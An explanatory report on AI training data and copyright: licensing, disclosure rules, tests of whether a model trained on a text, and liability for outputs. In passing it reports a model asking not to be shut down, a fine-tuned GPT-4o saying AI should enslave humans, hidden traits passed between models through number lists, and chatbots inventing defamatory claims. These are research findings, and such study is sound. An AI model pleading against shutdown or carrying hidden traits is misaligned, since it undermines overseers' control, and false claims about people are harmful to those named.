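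A rough calculation shows how much depends on who gets counted. Suppose AI companies paid $1 billion a year for the 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 archive:

- Each page would earn about 45 cents, before administrative costs.
- A blogger with 200 pages would earn about $91.
- A person with one page would earn less than ASCAP's smallest payment.

It is feasible to pay the blogger if she registers and gives her bank details, but not to find the owners of billions of other pages. Sag's argument is therefore strong against a rule that requires a licence for everything, but much weaker against one that requires payment to owners who come forward.

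Rights holders reply that licensing already works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in its brief in the OpenAI litigation, argues that "robust licensing markets" for training exist and cites deals for news, images, music and books. The publishers' groups AAP, N/MA and STM similarly argue in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that healthy licensing markets serve copyright's goals. According to their *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), STM, which represents academic publishers, wants training on its members' works "only with authorization, compensation, and attribution".

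These deals mostly involve large owners, so they do not address Sag's point about everyone else. Several also cover retrieval or display instead of training. A legislature could accept both arguments by requiring licences where owners offer them and allowing free use elsewhere. The EU's opt-out comes close to this, since owners who want payment can opt out and then negotiate.

### Do permission rules protect the largest AI companies?

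The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that overbroad licensing requirements would entrench the largest technology companies and shut out small developers. It offers no data, but licence prices make the claim plausible. Few startups or universities could pay one publisher $50 million a year, and a general-purpose model would need many such licences.

An owner can also refuse to license its data to a competitor at any price. Ross, which could not get a licence from Thomson Reuters, closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. In July 2024, 404 Media found that Google was the only major search engine still showing new Reddit posts. Reddit had blocked crawlers whose operators had no agreement with it, so smaller search engines lost material that Google could pay for.

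Older crawls give established companies only a limited advantage, because Common Crawl offers its archives to everyone. A new company can download pages that a newspaper has since closed to crawlers. The advantage is larger for recent articles and for private collections, such as the millions of books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

For open projects, whether they can use text by default matters more than the price of licensing it. The Apertus project had enough text for large-scale training after removing sites that had opted out, but a rule requiring everyone's permission would probably limit open projects to much smaller models, such as Comma. European universities can also rely on the research exception, but a startup that sells its models cannot.

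Publishers argue the opposite, that free use entrenches AI companies by letting them take readers and income from the people who produce the text. Evidence from the OpenAI litigation supports part of this. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote in an internal document that its products "are largely substitutive, period", and Microsoft's chief executive testified that chatbots had replaced some visits to the original sites, as Pachal reports. These admissions are strong evidence because they hurt the companies' own case. But they concern chatbots' answers, so requiring licences only for training might do little to bring readers back.

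Small companies and anti-monopoly campaigners do not all take the same side. Hendrix reports that Midjourney, Runway and Engine Advocacy, a startup lobby group, support OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York case, while the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, supports the publishers. OpenAI and Microsoft oppose paying for training data. They would have less reason to do so if licensing mainly protected them from competitors, although the cost could still hurt them even if it hurt smaller companies more.

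Free training data does not guarantee competition either. Japan's permissive rule has not made Japanese developers world leaders, probably because money and computing power matter more than copyright. No published study appears to have compared how many AI companies start up or survive under different consent rules.

### Alternatives to individual deals

Other schemes could pay more people without millions of negotiations, but some would take away the owner's right to refuse.

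| Scheme | Can the owner refuse? | How payment works | In use for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective licence | Yes, if joining is voluntary | AI companies pay one body, which divides the money | Yes, on a small scale |
| Levy | No | AI companies pay a charge on their products or revenue | Apparently not |
| Compulsory licence | No | Developers pay a price set by law or a public body | Proposed |
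| Public dataset | Usually, if the work is still in copyright | Governments or donors pay for collection, and sometimes for the works | Yes |

**Collective licences.** In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to join a "Spotify-like" collective licensing scheme (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). The scheme pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI service uses and whether it credits them. This payment model, like Cloudflare's plan to charge for appearances in AI results, suits retrieval better than training. But since September 2025, STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, has offered AI companies a collective licence that covers training.

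**Levies.** Many EU countries already charge a levy on devices that people use to copy music and films, and collecting societies share out the money. A similar levy on AI companies would not require anyone to trace particular texts. Schrepel reports that Szpunar thinks a tariff may work better than individual licences where negotiating costs are high. A levy based on revenue would also cost a startup little until it had customers. But someone would have to decide how to divide the money. Sag also thinks such a system would be more like a tax than a licence.

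A compulsory licence would let any developer use a work at a fixed price, so Thomson Reuters could not have refused Ross. An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025, with royalties due once a company sells its AI product. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the European Parliament has explored whether to require developers to license works. That duty would fall on developers, and owners might still be free to refuse. In the US, the Department of Justice supported OpenAI on fair use but told the court in New York that the president had encouraged Congress to consider licensing frameworks.

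**Public datasets.** Public collections help small developers most directly, because anyone can download them without negotiating. Examples include the Common Pile and the almost one million public-domain books that Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative released in 2025. The Harvard books contain about 242 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Apertus used. They have no living owners to pay, but they also contain no recent news. Japan's planned trials, in which owners supply works for a fee, could add newer material, but the government has not promised to make it free for everyone. Harvard's project also depended partly on funding from Microsoft and OpenAI.

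## Can anyone find out what a model was trained on?

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular text, but they can almost never prove that it was not. Many developers now have to publish summaries of their training data, but the largest companies describe it only in broad terms. Statistical tests that check a finished model for signs of a particular text are often wrong. Only a few open models come with training data that anyone can search.

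Suppose a novelist notices that a chatbot's story resembles her book. She could ask three separate questions:

- Was the book in the model's training data?
- Does the chatbot's text match the book?
- Did training on the book cause the chatbot to write that text?

A model may have trained on a book and write nothing like it. It may also produce a sentence from a book that wasn't in its training data, because the phrase is common. Even if the book was in the data and the model reproduces a long passage, it may have learned the passage from reviews that quoted it.

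### What developers have to disclose

The EU, California and Japan all ask developers to describe their training data, but none of them asks for a list of individual works. In the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California requires disclosure under *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024), known as AB 2013, whose first deadline was January 1, 2026. Japan's government adopted its voluntary Principles-Code on August 25, 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*.

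| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 | Japan's Principles-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | No; companies that accept it comply or explain why not |
| Who it covers | Developers of general-purpose models | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use | Developers, and companies that offer the public services built on generative AI |
| Websites crawled | Top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of datasets | Outline only |
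| Crawlers | Names, purposes, behaviour and dates | Not mentioned | Names, purposes and dates |
| Public datasets | Name of each large one | Sources or owners | Outline only |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and in which media | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Outline only |
| Amount of data | One of three size bands per medium | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Not mentioned |
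| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works | How the developer protects intellectual property |
| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it | Whether the developer used any | Whether and why the developer used any |
| Questions about a particular source | Answers are voluntary | Not mentioned | Answers expected, under conditions |

The list of domains is the most useful part of the EU form for a website's owner, but it covers only sites that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's archive only has to name the archive. The list is also limited to the top 10% of domains, which are unlikely to include a personal blog. The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily answer questions from owners of unlisted sites. Its AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly,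 but will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

California's questions are broader, and the answers reveal less. A developer that trained a model on the web can answer the question about protected works with "yes", from which an individual author learns almost nothing. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. A legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

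Only Japan has a procedure for asking about a particular source. Under the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, people who are suing, or preparing to sue or start mediation, can ask a company whether its training data includes a specific web address. They must explain why they are asking and promise to use the answer only for that purpose. AI users can ask a similar question if a model gives them something that resembles an existing work, but they must promise not to use the answer in litigation.

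In the code's example, an illustrator who finds AI images that resemble her work sends the company the address of her page, and the company tells her whether its data included that website. She cannot ask whether her drawing appears anywhere in the data, so she would not learn about copies on other sites. The company may charge a fee, limit the number of requests or explain that an answer is technically impossible.

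Even so, the code could help Japanese creators decide whether to sue. Chambers notes that Japan has no broad US-style discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's internal records. But it also warns companies that they can lose their trade secrets by disclosing too much, and advises them to publish only summaries or reasonable explanations. The Cabinet Office does not review what companies submit, and its own sample disclosures for the code give so little detail that the entire entry for web crawling is the word "Conducted".

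### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. Where the Commission's form calls for a list of domains, OpenAI describes types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Asked whether it has licensing deals with rights holders, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no, though the Commission's form has no such box. It explains that its partnerships may include access to archives.

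A newspaper could still use this document to check whether OpenAI could have had its articles, by searching its server logs for visits by GPTBot and looking up its pages in Common Crawl's public index. A hit in either place would not show that the article survived filtering. A page's absence from the index proves even less, because the index can fail to show pages that are still in the archive.

The dates are confusing, too. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013 – May 2026" as the period of its own crawling. But the company was founded in 2015 and introduced GPTBot in 2023, so the period may include older crawls by others. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says the company started collecting data in about 2018. That summary is only a few paragraphs long, covers all of OpenAI's systems at once and names no dataset.

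Other developers' disclosures are often just as general. Anthropic lists "physical texts" among its sources in a notice about model training. That would include the millions of books it bought and scanned, but an author cannot tell from the notice whether hers was among them. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many companies to model their California disclosures on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The size bands in the EU form are too wide to be informative. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion weights all fell into the top band of more than 10 trillion tokens.

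#### How good are the EU summaries?

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has done the most thorough check. By August 7, 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, the lab had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) gives most of the summaries a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not the release they used, so website owners could not check which of their pages were in it. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

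Open developers do better. The AI Accountability Lab gave an A and an A+ to the first summary for Apertus, the Swiss model trained without opted-out sites. Apertus's developers have also published how they filtered its data, so a publisher that had opted out by January 2025 can tell that they meant to exclude its site, though not copies of its articles elsewhere. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) lists the four versions of Apertus 1.5 that its newer summary covers, whereas Google published one document for a whole family of models.

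Commercial developers have a reason to be vague, since their choice of data may be a competitive advantage. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court, arguing among other things that the law violates its right to free speech and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, so the disclosure requirement remains in force.

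Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold the exact mix of sources than to withhold the names of websites. Website owners can already see OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in their server logs, so a list of crawled domains would mostly give each owner information they could have found themselves.

#### Transparency beyond the legal minimum

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had added harder questions and new companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about.

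The index also shows how a company can be open about its methods without identifying its data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same edition, cites Anthropic's statements that its crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids pages that require a login. A site owner can learn from these statements how to refuse crawling, but not what Anthropic has already collected.

#### What lawsuits can uncover

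US courts can force developers to reveal more than any of these summaries contains. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's library of pirated books comes from a lawsuit brought by authors. But plaintiffs still depend on the developer to search its own records. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in September 2026 a judge in California called Meta's claim to have used only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period "rather fanciful".

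### Do developers know what is in their data?

Some of the information owners want does not exist. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, which later carried out the *Consent in Crisis* audit, checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones used for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for about 70% of them, and the researchers put the error rate at over 50%. By tracing datasets to their creators, they reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. The correct licence was often stricter than the one on the hosting site.

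These figures are for 2023, and hosting sites may have corrected many entries since. But models trained on the mislabelled datasets remain in use, and a developer that copied a wrong licence into its records would unknowingly repeat the error. The audit also checked only the licence for each dataset as a whole, not whether its creator had the right to grant it.

A proposed California law, AB 412, would go further than AB 2013 by requiring developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that developers often do not have this information and could not realistically get it. This objection is convincing for web crawls, since many pages do not name an author, but much less so for books, because a company that buys and scans a million books can keep a list of their titles.

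### Was this text included?

If the developer will not answer, an outsider can test the model using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given document was in the training data. The test relies on models tending to predict text better if they trained on it.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced one well-known version, Min-K% Prob. The tester runs a document through the model, records the probability the model assigns to each token, and averages only the lowest ones, such as the bottom 20%. Almost any text contains unusual names or turns of phrase that would normally get low probabilities. If their probabilities are higher than expected, the model may have been trained on the document.

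Early tests of whether a model had trained on a particular text seemed more accurate than they were. Researchers often compared old Wikipedia articles, which the model had trained on, with articles about events after its training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple programs could tell such groups apart without using the model, for example from the dates in the text. The tests may therefore have detected an article's age rather than whether the model had trained on it.

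Tests of whether a document was in a model's training data mostly fail in fairer comparisons. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several on models with up to 12 billion weights and public training data. Most of the tests did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a language model usually sees a document only once or a few times among billions of others, so it leaves little trace. Another is that documents outside the training data often share phrases with documents in it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

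Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) got somewhat better results by training many comparison models, some with a document and some without it. But in realistic conditions, when their test was given one document used in training and one that wasn't, it identified the used one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Outsiders could not afford to train these comparison models for a leading commercial model.

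#### Why most hits can be wrong

Even a test with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time if the developer used only a small share of the documents. Suppose an archive holds a million documents and a developer trained on 1% of them. A test catches 20% of the documents that the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Used documents: 10,000 × 20% = 2,000 true hits
- Unused documents: 990,000 × 1% = 9,900 false hits
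- Share of hits that are right: 2,000 ÷ 11,900 ≈ 17%

About five out of six owners who got a positive result would be wrong to accuse the developer. The test would also miss 8,000 of the documents that the developer did use.

The same test is far more reliable when the developer has used a large share of the documents being tested. If the developer had trained on half of the archive, the test would give 100,000 true hits and 5,000 false ones, so 95% of the hits would be correct. A hit is therefore more likely to be correct for a page that was in every large web crawl than for a private newsletter.

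Outsiders usually do not know how often a test wrongly identifies a document as part of a commercial model's training data. To measure this, they would need documents that the model certainly did not train on but that resemble the disputed one in every other way. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such documents are almost impossible to find after the fact, so the usual tests are not sound evidence. The paper recommends planting random markers beforehand or getting the model to reproduce the text.

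An owner with many documents can also combine weak signals from all of them to test whether a model trained on them. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this method in *LLM Dataset Inference* and correctly identified which parts of a public collection a model had trained on, with no false alarms in their experiments. But the owner needs similar texts that it never published. A newspaper might use old drafts, if their style matches that of its published articles.

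#### Planted markers

An owner can avoid the problem of finding a comparison by planting a random marker in their text. A photographer might generate 1,000 random strings of characters, pick one at random, and hide it on every page of her website. If a model later predicts that string better than all 999 others, that is evidence it was trained on her pages. Because she picked the string at random, the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000.

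The main difficulty is that the marker must appear many times in the training data. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested this on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, using random-looking codes already in its training data. They could reliably detect codes that appeared at least 90 times.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), researchers hid invented sentences in books that were then used to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. Their test could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. With 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, it could tell planted sequences from unplanted ones about 75% of the time. A larger model might memorize them better.

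Developers also remove repeated passages from their data, which would delete many markers. And markers do nothing for pages that crawlers have already copied.

#### Extracting memorised books

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues divided books into short excerpts and measured how likely a model was to continue each one exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised 4.4% of it.

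The figure was far lower for most books, including 0.13% for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the authors' case against Meta. Meta had used the plaintiffs' books in training, so the model was very probably trained on this one, but the test would have missed it. Failing to extract a text is therefore no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

Researchers have also extracted books from commercial models. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. These models date from 2025, so the results do not show what current models would reproduce.

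Extraction identifies the text but not its source. Harry Potter is quoted all over the web, so a single matching paragraph could come from a fan site. Quotations are much less likely to explain nearly a whole book, but even a whole book does not show whether the developer bought it or downloaded a pirated copy. The Munich court in GEMA v OpenAI treated memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, so extraction is also important as legal evidence.

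### Does the output match the training data?

Anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with a known book. Searching everything the model trained on is possible only if the developer has released the data. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its Olmo models, and its OLMoTrace tool searches their training text while a user waits. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *OLMoTrace*:

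1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, since phrases such as "on the other hand" match millions of documents.
3. It retrieves documents that contain each remaining stretch.
4. It ranks them by how closely their subject fits the whole conversation.

The search covers about 4.6 trillion tokens and usually takes a few seconds. A user who asks about a historical date might find the model's exact sentence in an encyclopedia article, a school worksheet and three copied blog posts.

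OLMoTrace's makers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, since the model could have produced the same sentence without learning it from that document. The tool also cannot find documents that the model paraphrased or translated. But because the training data is public, users can search it to check whether it contains a particular text. No one outside OpenAI or Anthropic can search the training data for ChatGPT or Claude in this way.

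### Did the text cause the output?

The clearest test of cause would be to train the model again without the document and see whether the answer changes. Checking every document in C4 this way would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions are a mathematical shortcut that estimates the result without retraining. For a document *z* and an answer *y*, the estimate is:

```
influence of z on y  ≈  ∇log p(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)
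```

The first term is the direction in which the model's weights would move to make the answer more likely, and the last term is the equivalent direction for the document. *H* describes how sharply the model's errors grow as its weights change, and its inverse adjusts for some weights being easier to move than others. If the two directions agree after that adjustment, the influence is positive, meaning that training on the document probably made the answer more likely.

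In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They traced one response in which a model asked not to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential training texts mainly shared phrases with the response. For the largest, they had related themes, such as survival and AIs with human emotions, even where the wording differed, so a tool that looks only for matching words would miss them.

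Influence and matching can point to different documents, because the page that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) estimated influence for a model with eight billion weights across its full training set of 160 billion tokens. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the paper's method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer.

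These estimates have serious limits as evidence. They require the model's weights and training data, which outsiders rarely have, and they rely on approximations that can fail for large networks. They also understate the influence of copied text. If 500 websites print the same poem, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each copy's estimated influence is close to zero, even if the model learned the poem from those copies and the author's work clearly contributed to an answer.

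### How synthetic data breaks the record

All these methods become less useful when a model learns from another model's writing. Suppose an older model trains on a novel and then writes thousands of reading exercises about its plot, and a newer model trains on the exercises but not on the novel. The newer model can describe the plot because someone copied the novel to train the older model, but a search for matching sentences may find nothing. A membership test might even wrongly identify the novel as part of the newer model's training data, since the exercises would make the novel's names and events easier to predict.

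The EU form tries to address this by asking developers to name the models that wrote their synthetic data and link to those models' summaries. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 but does not link to their summaries. It says it also used specialised internal and third-party models, which it does not name. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) covers one of the three named models. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but none for the Sol version. A rights holder trying to trace a text back through these models would soon have no more documents to check.

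The only thing California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose about synthetic data is whether they used it. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), for example, lists "synthetic distilled data" as a source. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, but the law does not require developers to name the stronger model.

Even a complete and accurate list of a model's training data may not explain the model's output to someone who reads it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model.

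## Who answers for what a model does with its training data?

A developer can be liable for how it got its training data, for what its model does later, or for both. Permission to train resolves much of the liability for getting the data, but little of the liability for what the model does later. If a model's output copies a protected work, Japanese law first considers the user responsible but can treat the provider as the infringer. German courts have held providers directly responsible. In the US, a Supreme Court ruling of March 2026 makes it harder to hold providers liable for what their users do. Courts can order a company to pay or to delete files, but methods for removing a work from a finished model are unreliable.

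### Two kinds of accountability

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows that a company can owe a lot of money for how it got its data. The judge had found the training itself lawful, and the authors did not claim that Claude's output copied their books.

A developer can have a licence for all its training data and still end up with a model that gives harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. Another AI model had written the original programs, so there was no human author to ask for consent. The retrained model became harmful on questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

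Advocate General Szpunar similarly writes in his opinion in the Google case that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's implications.

### Who is liable when an output copies a work?

#### Japan

Suppose a shop asks an image generator for a cheerful fox to print on its bags. The result closely resembles a character by an illustrator nobody at the shop has heard of. To win a copyright claim, the illustrator has to show that the shop's fox is similar to hers in its creative expression and was based on hers. Someone who independently draws the same fox does not infringe.

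Reliance is difficult to apply to AI. Ueno explains that a person who saw a work but has completely forgotten it may not have relied on it, and it is unclear what forgetting would mean for a model. When a government committee discussed the problem in 2017, some participants warned that if courts never found reliance, people could use AI to copy works without liability, or falsely claim that an AI had made a copy they drew themselves. Others replied that if training on a work were always enough to prove reliance, independent creation would no longer be a defence.

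The 2024 *General Understanding* is a compromise. If the model trained on the illustrator's fox, reliance is generally presumed, even though the shop did not know her work. The shop can rebut the presumption by showing that the model cannot output the fox's creative expression, for example because of a technical safeguard. Ueno notes that it still needs to be worked out when this would succeed.

This is difficult for the shop because the facts it needs are about the provider's system. The illustrator has a similar problem, since she needs evidence that her fox was in the training data. Japan's voluntary Principles-Code at least lets her ask whether the data included her web page.

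If she wins, the shop has to stop using the design, because an injunction requires no fault, but it owes damages only if it acted intentionally or negligently. According to Chambers, a court could consider whether the prompt aimed to imitate an existing work, whether a person checked the result and how far the shop relied on the provider's terms of use. Trade mark law is stricter because it doesn't require reliance on an existing work, so a generated logo can infringe a registered one that the model never trained on.

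The illustrator may prefer to sue the provider, which has more money and can stop the model from drawing her fox for others. Normally the user is the infringer, as the person who physically made the copy. But under what Chambers calls the normative-actor doctrine, a court can treat someone else as the infringer if that party was really responsible. Several factors matter for an AI provider:

- It is more likely to be liable if its model frequently produces infringing material.
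- It is also more likely to be liable if it knew that output resembling existing works was highly probable and did nothing to prevent it.
- Technical measures against such output make liability less likely.
- If infringing output is rare, the provider is unlikely to be liable even when a user deliberately prompts the model for a copy.

The same doctrine applies to AI agents, so a court could hold either the company that built an agent or the user who set it up responsible for what it copies. Japan has no general safe harbour for model providers, and courts have decided too few cases to settle how much each factor counts. An illustrator will often find the first factor hard to prove, because only the provider can see how often its model produces copies.

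In Japan, output filters therefore help the provider show that it tried to prevent copying, and they may help the user rebut the presumption of reliance.

#### The EU

In *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, Mäkitalo-Saarinen explains that the Munich court in GEMA v OpenAI held OpenAI responsible for the song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because it had selected the training data and operated the system. The users' prompts contributed little to the result because they simply asked for the words of a song. If a user pasted in half the lyrics and asked for the rest, OpenAI would have a better argument that it was not responsible.

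According to the CJEU's summary, Szpunar's proposed test for press articles depends partly on a provider's countermeasures, which makes it closer to the Japanese doctrine. But the test does not start by assuming that the user is the infringer.

#### The United States

US law distinguishes direct infringement, in which the defendant makes the copy, from contributory infringement, in which the defendant is responsible for someone else's copying. In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), contributory infringement now requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only if the company encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

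Because of the ruling, the Supreme Court set aside a $46.7 million verdict against another internet provider, in Texas, on April 6, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The firm expects that AI companies may also rely on Cox. Sterne Kessler thinks the decision will probably limit claims against AI companies, because generative AI, like internet access, has many lawful uses. Under Cox, a company is not liable merely because it knows that people could misuse its product. In Japan, a provider is more likely to be liable if it knows that infringing output is highly probable and does nothing.

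Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is already using Cox to try to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Cox may help AI companies less than they hope, because an image generator makes the picture, while an internet provider carries files that other people chose. Copyright owners can therefore claim that the AI company is liable for direct infringement, which requires no intent. The company can answer that the user caused the copy, like a customer at a self-service photocopier. US courts have not settled which view is right.

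| | Japan | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who publishes an infringing output | Liable, with reliance presumed if the model trained on the work | Generally liable under national law | Liable even if unaware, though innocence can reduce damages |
| Provider | Liable if a court considers it the responsible party | Held liable in Munich; the EU's highest court has yet to rule | Contributory liability requires intent; direct liability is unsettled |
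| Effect of preventive measures | Favour the provider and may help the user | Favour the provider under Szpunar's test | May help the provider show that it had no intent |

### False statements about people and companies

A chatbot can also harm someone by making a false statement about them. In that case, it matters whether the error came from a document or from the model.

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher together with the German word for a scam. The AI Overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and associated it with companies that trap people in subscriptions. None of the cited pages made that connection. The first, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher, according to PPC Land. The publisher and a related company sued, and on May 28 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction with fines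 of up to €250,000 per violation.

German courts have usually held search engines responsible for other people's statements only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement. It gave three main reasons:

- The overview put its answer in its own words and structure instead of listing links.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources.
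- The publishers had nobody else to sue, because no website had made those claims.

Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. It also held that a later revision of the system did not remove the risk of the same thing happening again.

The result might be different if a newspaper had made the false accusation and the overview had repeated it. The first reason would still apply, but the second and third would not, because the claim would have a source and the publishers could sue the newspaper. It would not matter in either situation whether Google had permission to use the newspaper's articles.

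Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*) sees German courts converging on direct liability and cites similar decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That conclusion is somewhat premature. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

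Defamation suits are harder to win in the US, especially for public figures. Public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because its Bard chatbot allegedly generated statements accusing him of sexual assault and linking him to a white supremacist. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's theory of actual malice, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. Starbuck says he learned this from the chatbot.

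A Delaware judge called the theory behind Starbuck's defamation suit against Google "sensational" but let the case proceed in July 2026 because the parties had not yet exchanged evidence (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The chatbot's account of its own programming is weak evidence, since a model that generates false accusations can also generate a false account of how it was programmed. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case over ChatGPT's false claim that a radio host had embezzled money. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

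### How far do remedies reach into a trained model?

Most legal remedies leave the model as it is.

| Remedy | Effect on the trained model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | None | A rich company can pay and carry on |
| Deleting the dataset | None, though later models cannot use it | Other copies remain |
| Output filter | None; it only blocks some answers | Users may get around it |
| Unlearning | Changes the weights | The knowledge often comes back |
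| Retraining without the work | Replaces the model | Very expensive, and copies may remain in the data |
| Destroying the model | Ends its use by that company | Cannot recall copies that others have downloaded |

Anthropic's settlement combined the first two and did not require changes to its models. In the Munich lyrics case, the court found lyrics in the model itself, and a filter on ChatGPT's answers would not remove them.

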